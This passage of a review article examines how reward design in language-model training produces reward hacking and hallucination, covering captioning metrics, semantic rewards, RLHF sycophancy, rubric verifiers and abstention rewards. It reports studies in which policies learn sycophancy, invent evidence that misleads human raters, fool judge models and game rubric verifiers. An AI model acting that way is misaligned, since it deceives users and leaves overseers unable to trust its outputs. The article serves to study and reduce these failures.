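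| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models. TopDown, which gained the most, also had the largest increase in the share of captions with an invented object, from about one in twelve to almost one in seven. That share fell slightly for FC and did not change for LRCN. The three models for which it rose all have an attention mechanism, which lets them focus on different parts of the image as they write. They also had the lowest shares to begin with, which left more room for an increase.

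A caption that invents an object can score higher than an accurate one. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, "A woman is talking on a cell phone" had a CIDEr score of 0.54. Another model described her as "sitting on a *bench*", which was not in the picture, and its caption scored 0.87. In a separate test, Rohrbach and colleagues prevented TopDown from naming absent objects. Its caption for a photograph of a bed then changed from one about a cat to an accurate one about a blanket and a pillow, and CIDEr fell from 69.7 to 52.5.

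CIDEr is weakly sensitive to such errors. Across individual captions, its correlation with the absence of invented objects was 0.26 for FC, 0.23 for Att2In and 0.19 for TopDown. CIDEr training had the worst effect on TopDown, where the correlation was weakest, and the best on FC, where it was strongest. One would expect this order if the reward's insensitivity caused the problem, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

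The way a model chooses its final caption also affects how often it invents objects. The table's results come from beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step. When Att2In kept only one, its CIDEr-trained version invented objects in 10.8% of captions instead of 12.2%. Narrower searches made the models without CIDEr training worse, so at that setting CIDEr training did not increase Att2In's rate. TopDown's increase is much larger and is better evidence that CIDEr training can do harm.

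The invented objects tend to reflect common patterns in language. The most common was a dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top", and invented surfboards appeared in beach scenes. When Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of TopDown one at a time, the versions that invented more objects made more of the errors that a text-only model would make. Another method trained a captioner to produce captions that a classifier could not distinguish from human ones. It lowered CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3 but cut the share of captions with an invented object from 10.7% to 8.2%.

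Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, reproduced the main result with two attention models. CIDEr training raised the score of UpDown (listed above as TopDown-BB) from 108.4 to 121.5. It also raised the share of UpDown's captions with an invented object from 10.1% to 11.9%. For AoA, a newer model, that share barely rose, from 9.1% to 9.6%.

They also tried giving the models a list of objects in the image, which a separate detector supplied at test time. Both models invented less with this list. CIDEr training now lowered UpDown's share from 6.4% to 5.9% instead of raising it, but it still raised AoA's share from 7.1% to 7.8%.

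As another fix, Biten and colleagues edited the training captions to break up habitual pairings. For example, they changed "a person is playing with a dog" to "a fork is playing with a dog" and changed the object list to match. The version that worked best for the AoA model with the object list reduced the share of captions with an invented object after CIDEr training from 7.8% to 7.0%, but CIDEr also fell, from 119.6 to 116.0.

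### Rewards for similar meaning

Gehrmann says that the move from lexical to semantic measures "significantly reduced reward-hacking" because models no longer collected relevant words without fluent text around them. A semantic reward may well discourage "The table is on the kitchen mug", but "The mug is on the kitchen floor" is fluent even when the input doesn't support it. Most of the recent experiments with semantic rewards have not measured whether these rewards also reduce unsupported content.

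In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer and explain questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. One part of the reward was the similarity between the embeddings of the model's explanation and a tutor's. Almost any two explanations had similar embeddings, so the researchers subtracted the explanation's similarity to an average text from this score and multiplied the difference by four. Other parts rewarded a correct final answer, the right format and the presence of written reasoning.

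Judge models preferred the explanations produced with the semantic reward, which had an Elo rating of 1554.4, compared with 1507.1 for those produced with ROUGE-L. That 47-point gap corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Accuracy on reasoning questions was nearly identical, at 0.581 with the semantic reward and 0.580 with ROUGE-L. Both versions also rewarded correct answers, so this result is weak evidence of what a similarity reward would do alone. Pappone and colleagues describe the explanations as more faithful, but their evidence is the judges' preference, and a judge can prefer a well-written explanation that contains an error.

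Instead of relying on a general embedding, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained a small network, PrefBERT, to predict how people would rate an answer when compared with a reference. They then used PrefBERT, ROUGE-L and BERTScore as separate rewards for a language model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 and human raters scored the results from 1 to 5:

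| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 |

PrefBERT ranked first with both GPT-4 and the human raters, who were four of the researchers, but its lead over ROUGE-L was 0.61 points with GPT-4 and only 0.05 with the humans. The raters also disagreed on whether the older measures had made the model worse. Some of PrefBERT's advantage may come from formatting, since the share of answers with structured formatting rose from 29% to 81%, and the raters often found such answers easier to read. Factuality was one of several criteria for the overall rating, so the ratings do not show whether the answers became more factual.

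The ROUGE-L run also doesn't look like a typical case of reward hacking, because the reward rose by only about 0.05 during training. The model became more repetitive and tended to give generic definitions, which Li and colleagues attribute to a weak training signal. GRPO may have made this worse by dividing by the standard deviation, because tiny differences in ROUGE-L can then produce advantages of normal size.

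Semantic rewards can also miss faults of form. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for Tibetan translation and headline writing by rewarding similarity to a reference under a multilingual embedding. Judge models preferred its headlines to those of a model trained to imitate the references, although its headlines shared fewer words with the references. But an answer that mixes languages can still score highly under a multilingual embedding, so the researchers added a reward for using a single script.

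The script check is described as a hard constraint, but its result is added to the similarity reward. Similarity contributes up to 1.5 points and a consistent script contributes 1. A mixed-language answer with perfect similarity therefore gets 1.5, slightly more than the 1.45 for a consistent answer whose similarity is 0.3 before weighting. Multiplying the similarity reward by the result of the check would prevent this.

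In *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Thai titles for Chinese news articles. They had few Thai references, so they compared each title with the Chinese source. They scored the titles with a *reranker*, a model that estimates whether a text is relevant to a search query. They used the source as the query and multiplied the reranker's probability of answering "yes" by a language check to get the reward.

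A longer title can mention more of the article and so seem more relevant. With only the language check as a safeguard, titles grew to an average of 866.6 characters, compared with 162.1 for the references. Penalties for length and repetition reduced the average to 531.7. The length penalty applied only to outputs more than 2.5 times as long as their batch's median, so if all the outputs grew together, none was penalized. A length limit tied to the source cut the average to 179.7, but a judge model then scored the titles lower on entities, events and factual consistency.

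Su and colleagues used the reward only as an intermediate stage, then trained the model once more on 10,000 titles translated into Thai, which restored the format. In 72.3% of comparisons, a judge preferred the final model's titles to those of a model that had skipped the reinforcement learning. The model had evidently learned something useful about the articles from the reward, even though its outputs right after reinforcement learning were unusable as titles. An ordinary embedding reward caused less length inflation, but its scores for good and bad titles were close together and it gave weaker results.

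*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured general meaning and specific facts separately. The researchers trained models to reconstruct a short text from the internal state of a language model that had read it. A judge model scored whether the reconstruction supported correct answers about the gist of the original. A separate program computed an F1 score by comparing the names and numbers in the reconstruction with those in the original. When the researchers optimised only the gist score, it rose from 0.254 to 0.363, but the F1 score fell from 0.232 to 0.201.

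The experiment used direct preference optimisation rather than GRPO, and the gist reward came from a judge rather than an embedding, so it is only indirect evidence about embedding rewards. It does show that a model can convey the general meaning of a text better while losing some of its particulars.

A test on summaries of patient notes found a similar trade-off, even though the reward this time combined scores for gist, details, and names and numbers. After four rounds of training, the score for the patient's main complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But the share of correct answers about the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as for answers given without any text. The share of answers that gave the patient's age to within two years fell from 49% to 27%.

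On this evidence, Gehrmann's claim holds for one kind of hacking, because semantic measures can discourage outputs that just string relevant words together. However, these measures have introduced other problems of form, and none of these experiments shows that they reduce unsupported statements.

### When word overlap works

Word overlap can be an effective reward when the correct text allows little variation. Wang and colleagues reward the policy when another model can guess the instruction from its response, and they score the guess by its unigram F1 against the original instruction. GRPO training with a 1.7-billion-parameter guesser raised the average score on five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.6, while using the same model to judge responses directly raised it to 63.5. The largest gain was on a test of following precise instructions, from 75.4 to 81.3.

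The method mainly rewards staying on topic. Choosing among four responses, where chance is 25%, it found the best one 59.6% of the time on a test with off-topic alternatives, but only 27.9% of the time on a test of factual accuracy. The answers "On the kitchen table" and "On the kitchen floor" both suggest the question "Where is the mug?", so the method has no basis for preferring the true one.

The choice of which texts to compare matters as much as the choice of measure. Wang and colleagues also computed F1 directly between the instruction and the response, so a response that simply repeats the instruction gets a perfect score. On two of four benchmarks, choosing the highest-scoring response gave worse results as the number of candidates grew.

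*BLEUBERI* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer, can also be an effective reward for open-ended instructions. GRPO uses only relative scores, so the reward only needs to rank better answers above worse ones often enough. This is more likely when the reference is good and the candidates differ in substance.

Li and colleagues took some of their references from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and they warn that many of these answers may be poor or false. A policy earns more reward the more closely its output resembles the reference, even when the reference is false. Poor references cannot fully explain their weak ROUGE-L result, though, because GPT-4's ratings fell by similar amounts on all three sets of questions, only one of which came from the forum.

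Overlap can also be measured only on the words that carry facts. Zhao and colleagues used their F1 score for names and numbers as a separate reward. If the source contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", the score is 2/5, or 0.4, so both omissions and inventions lower it. Training on this score alone raised it from 0.232 to 0.242 and left the gist score almost unchanged. Combining it with rewards for gist and details reversed most of the drop in accuracy on names and numbers that those rewards had caused.

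This works only for texts that contain names or numbers. The score is undefined for "The mug is on the kitchen table", and extending it to ordinary nouns would still count the synonyms "counter" and "worktop" as a mismatch.

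## Rewards from human preferences, judge models and rubrics

Many requests have no single correct response to compare an answer with. Two good explanations of how to treat a sprained ankle, for example, may have few words in common. For such tasks, developers base the reward on an evaluator's opinion of the answer. The evaluator can be a group of people, a model that predicts people's choices, or a general language model with grading instructions. Any of them can recognise a good paraphrase, but an evaluator without the underlying evidence can check only how an answer reads and whether it fits the evaluator's existing knowledge.

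### From opinions to a number

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

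Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. Scoring the chosen answer one point higher lowers the loss to 0.31, and scoring it one point lower raises the loss to 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. A high score means people would probably choose the answer over others, whether or not it is true.

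Even a perfectly fitted reward model reproduces its raters' mistakes. Suppose raters without the camera record choose "I can see it by the kettle, on the kitchen table" over an honest "I haven't found it yet" 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward for the invented answer is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the invented answer over the honest one by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the invented one ends up with 98% of their combined probability.

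A judge model needs no such fitting, because a developer can write grading instructions for an existing language model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train judges to give each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. To distinguish answers more finely, they average the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. A judge can also compare answers in pairs, and each answer's reward is then the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. Training with this format took about six times as long, because the judge has to compare every pair of answers in the group. In both formats, the judge can check an answer against its instructions and its own knowledge, but it cannot check statements about a document or room that is missing from its prompt.

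A *rubric* divides the judgement into yes-or-no criteria written for one question. A judge model, here called the *verifier*, marks each criterion k as met (gₖ = 1) or not met (gₖ = 0). Desirable properties have positive weights wₖ and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is

R = [ Σ wₖgₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights ] / Σ |wₖ|

An answer thus earns the weight of each desirable property it has and each undesirable property it avoids. The table shows the scores from a small rubric for two answers about the mug, which is on the kitchen table. One agent guesses from the hallway and claims to see the mug. The other has searched only the bedroom and says so.

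| Criterion (weight) | Invented sighting, verifier lacks the camera record | Invented sighting, verifier has the record | Honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right room (3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Names the right surface (3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reports what the camera recorded (3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claims no sighting missing from the record (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Giving the verifier the record corrects its mistakes, but the invented answer still scores higher because six of the rubric's ten points are for naming the right place.

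### Why appearance earns reward

An evaluator who has no time to check the facts in a medical answer has to rely on visible features, such as detail and a confident tone. In ordinary answers these features carry some information about quality, so a reward model learns to give them weight. But a policy can often add them more easily than it can improve the content, so during training they spread to poor answers and become a worse sign of quality.

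The incentive to write longer answers depends on how often the evaluator catches errors. Suppose an answer gains one point for each claim the evaluator accepts and loses two for each claim it recognises as false. If the evaluator catches every false claim, adding a claim raises the expected reward only when the claim is more than two-thirds likely to be true. If it catches half of them, the threshold drops to one-third. If it catches fewer than one-third, every extra claim raises the expected reward, even one the policy made up.

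Evaluators reward confidence for a similar reason. A word like "probably" protects an answer only if the evaluator might discover that the claim is wrong. Otherwise, it makes the answer seem less informative. Evaluators can also see good formatting at a glance and recognise agreement with the user without outside evidence, but they have to follow an argument to judge a correction. Wang and colleagues note that a judge model passes on its own blind spots and preferences in much the same way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy (seeking approval by agreeing or flattering), self-praise and excessive length as common ways to exploit rubric rewards.

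### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this incentive in existing data. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. It predicted 71.3% of new pairs correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

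They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, on 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score with a similar reward model.

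Optimising for the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 ordinary answers made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, it became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

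The formula for the optimal policy suggests one reason for such differences. If s is the share of answers that agree with the user, light optimisation changes it by about

s(1 − s) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of other answers) / β

The result therefore depends on what the starting model writes. If it makes corrections without explaining them, agreeing answers may score higher on average and become more common. The same reward model can make agreement rarer when the starting model explains its corrections well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training makes agreement more common. As *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the mechanism, training amplifies a correlation between agreement and high reward that already exists in the starting model's answers.

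*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did so. When the user named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. They had been trained to imitate example answers as well as through preference optimisation, so the comparison does not show that the reward caused the behaviour.

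*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on sycophancy does not measure whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. This omission matters less for grounding than for claims about flattery, because a factual answer that changes with the user's opinion is a problem whether or not the user notices.

### Wrong answers that people accept

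Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code. People then had three minutes to judge each argument, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge each program.

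| Task and reward | Increase in answers people approved | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The models had invented evidence before this training, but people found what they invented afterward more convincing. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The trained models' wrong programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote.

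Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code behind the story results and found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that neither reward model received the story when scoring answers. The policy received only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Under those conditions, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not distinguish invented quotations from real ones.

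Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full story, used a newer starting model and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. In the programming task, the length limit had cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions, so the critique applies less there.

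Wen and colleagues say, in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the story to imitate people who lack the time to check long texts. Their story results are therefore weak evidence about reward models that receive the source, but better evidence about those that do not. Scoring a household agent's report without its camera record would create the same conditions.

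### Judge models that a policy can mislead

A judge model can check a summary poorly even when it has the source. Gehrmann asked several language models whether the source article supported each of 7,793 summaries. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements, compared with 0.59 for a dedicated model trained on similar data. Two reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. This suggests that the two models rely on similar cues, in which case using one to check the other would catch few extra errors. Gehrmann cautions that quirks in the human labels may explain part of the judges' lower scores.

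Liu and colleagues trained policies against such judges, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and training smaller models to imitate its scores. When the smaller judge scored answers without reasoning first, every policy's gold-judge score eventually fell while its training reward rose. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it.

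Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high scores from the gold judge. But when Liu and colleagues inspected their most successful policy, they found it had learned to mislead judge models instead of doing what the user asked. Its outputs also beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark that used another judge. A stronger judge therefore cannot reveal this kind of hacking if the same tricks work on it.

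Judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict how well they worked in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement, slightly above the 85.9 of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (100 is perfect agreement). But during training, the gold judge's scores fell for policies trained with the larger judge and rose for those trained with the smaller one.

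### Errors in applying a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, separates errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and another on 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. In each domain, they trained once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

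A panel of three judges from different model families, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the trained models' answers using the same rubrics but did not influence training. On answers from the starting model, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They defined

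exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates cover only new credits, so the 65% does not mean that most of the final score was undeserved. In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was still 0.36 at step 450. The model had improved, but the verifier's score kept rising after the improvement stopped.

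Growth in the gap between two judges' scores is better evidence of hacking than the size of the gap, because judges that differ in strictness will disagree even about a model that nobody has trained against either of them. *Rubric Dropout* therefore treats only a widening gap as a sign of hacking. By a similar standard, exploitation grew under the weak verifier and stayed roughly constant under the strong one.

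The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, it listed two symptoms when the criterion required three.
- In 34.6%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied or left out. For example, it accepted a recommendation without the reason that the criterion also required.
- In 29.4%, the verifier accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

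The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed during training. The policy seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often, without finding new ones.

### What a rubric leaves out

To find gaps in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after the medical run with the strong verifier. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

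| Quality | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weights are a likely explanation. Criteria that require some content to be present, such as a list of symptoms or advice to consult a doctor, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that require correctness or the absence of something undesirable made up only 8.6%. Listing facts that an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of content criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13 points to the reward on a 100-point scale. The share of correctness and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the reward by less than 0.2 points.

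Adding material therefore increased the reward, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers are less concise, and they are also less relevant when the extra material strays from the question. Safety disclaimers improved the most, meeting their criteria 60.4% of the time after training, up from 25.6%, but the safety rating fell slightly.

The drop in factual correctness does not require a higher error rate, because the judges scored answers by their number of errors. One or two errors gave a score of 5, and three or four gave a 3. Answers that met more of the content requirements tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed. If a tenth of claims are false, an answer with 10 claims has one error on average, and an answer with 28 has almost three. The longer answer scores about two points lower even though its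 claims are just as reliable.

The instructions for the comparison without a rubric also favoured short answers, because judges had to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but another might have produced a smaller preference for the starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlational evidence for the cause, because they did not train with different weights. A training run that gave more weight to correctness would test it directly.

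### The self-internalization gap

The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. During training the policy never receives the rubric, so it has to learn what a good answer usually contains. If it is learning this, its ordinary answers should become more like those it writes with the rubric in its prompt. To measure the difference, they had the policy write ten answers to each question with the rubric, then computed how probable it found the same answers without it:

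Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

This is the *self-internalization gap*. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the rubric makes less difference. For example, a token with a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it contributes log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's rubric score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifiers, the gap closed until partway through training, then levelled off or widened again near the point where the panel's score peaked. The training reward was highest at or near the end, so it did not indicate that peak. With the strong verifiers, the gap kept closing. In separate runs with models of three sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with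 0.45–1.81% below when stopping at the highest training reward.

A model could also close the gap by getting worse at following the rubric, but the researchers ruled this out for the weak verifiers because the panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed high throughout. A greater limitation is that the gap measures progress towards satisfying the rubric, even where the rubric is incomplete. The gap kept closing in the strong medical run, although the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model.

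### The case for these rewards

Rubrics and judges allow training on questions that an answer checker cannot score, and a better verifier makes a large difference. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, training with the strong verifier raised the score from 0.214 to 0.316. With the weak verifier, the score rose to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to content that should be present, so its scores can miss some of the same faults. In ratings without a rubric, the strong verifier reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

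The strong verifier also matched human experts about as well as the panel's members did. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both domains, and the panel's members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the credits the panel rejected in runs with the strong verifier may therefore have been correct.

A reward model trained on human preferences can also reward true answers when it is given the evidence. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues used a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers, which scored the policy's answers without using the correct ones. When the full story was available, training on that score still made the policy much more accurate.

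## Rewards for a correct short answer, and when to say "I don't know"

Many questions have a recorded short answer, such as a number, a name or the location of a mug. For these questions, developers can use *answer matching* instead of having a judge rate the whole answer. A program extracts the final answer from the policy's output and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A match may require identical text, or a judge model may decide whether the two answers mean the same thing.

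The extraction rule matters more than one might expect. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher asked a model with half a billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems and put each final answer between two tags. According to a judge model, 140 of 500 outputs ended in the right answer. Three simple rules gave different counts:

| Rule for a match | Outputs credited | Wrong outputs among them | Right outputs missed |
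|---|---|---|---|
| The right number appears anywhere | 192 | 57 | 5 |
| The last number is right | 133 | 5 | 12 |
| The number between the tags is right | 46 | 2 | 96 |

The first rule credits outputs that mention the correct number but then give a different final answer. The third rule rejects most correct answers because the model often left out the tags.

Rewarding the tags alone had a much worse effect. Over 100 training steps, the share of outputs with correct tags rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. The reward was the same whether the number between the tags was right or wrong. When accuracy made up 70% of the reward and format 30%, both improved. The researcher ran each version only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

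### When a guess pays

Under answer matching, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if the chance is one in a thousand. To change this, a developer can charge for wrong answers or pay for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −c and an abstention a, guessing pays when

p − c(1 − p) > a, that is, when p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

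*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 on average, so it beats declining only when p is above 2/3. In the earlier example, the mug was on the kitchen table in six homes out of ten. A guess from the hallway would earn 0.8 on average, less than the 1 for "I don't know", and a search that succeeds nine times in ten would earn 1.7. If the mug were on the table in eight homes out of ten, however, the guess would earn 1.4 and beat declining, even though the agent hadn't looked. The threshold depends only on how likely the answer is to be right.

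KnowRL also rewards the policy's written reasoning, which changes the threshold for guessing. This reward equals the share of the reasoning's factual claims that a reference text supports, or 0 if there are no claims. If an attempt's reasoning is fully supported and a refusal's has no supported claims, the attempt gains an extra point, and guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing when p is above 1/3.

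Kalai and colleagues argue that the same incentive operates outside training. Developers want their models to do well on the benchmarks that dominate public rankings, and most of these give no credit for admitting uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known examples, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and HLE. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how existing benchmarks are scored rather than add new hallucination tests, which developers could treat as a side issue. They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above t. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

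Other papers have tried to put the idea into practice. *I-CALM* (2026) states the payoffs in the prompt without training the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that a fixed abstention reward trains in a single attitude to risk, although a doctor and a quiz player need different ones. It instead trains the model on confidence targets stated in the prompt, and notes that an earlier attempt at this failed to produce different behaviour for different targets. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests models over a range of thresholds, where the ratio of right to wrong answers should rise with the threshold. Better benchmark scoring would give developers a reason to train for abstention, but the failed attempt suggests that the right payoffs alone do not teach models to abstain.

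In principle, a model could keep guessing and mark its guesses with words such as "probably", but current models do this poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers. Hedges did carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how rewarding right answers affects refusals. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on unanswerable questions. One 7-billion-parameter model said "I don't know" to 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. After training, none of the four models refused more than 16% of the questions in any of three test sets. The researchers call this drop in refusals the hallucination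 tax.

In one test problem, somebody erases one of the consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. The researchers had removed the original problem's statement that the numbers start at 1. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

To fix this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. Refusals on the unanswerable word problems rose to between 79% and 85% in three of the models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 4%, and it did not learn to refuse until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by up to five percentage points, and by as much as ten on one small test. With half the training problems unanswerable, one model's average accuracy dropped from 55% to 45%.

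This reward trains the policy to refuse only when a problem might be unanswerable, which is narrower than admitting ignorance. Suppose a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and the policy would solve it with probability p if the problem had an answer. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p. When the problem certainly has an answer, u is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than refusing.

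The trained models nevertheless refused far more often on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, with one model's refusal rate rising from 9% to 99%. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the results don't show whether that model would also refuse factual questions it could answer. The training data may also have encouraged some unnecessary refusals, because only about 87% of the edited problems that the researchers checked by hand were unanswerable.

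### Paying for abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, reward abstention when the policy lacks knowledge, without labelling any question as unanswerable. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents, and tried several rewards for abstaining:

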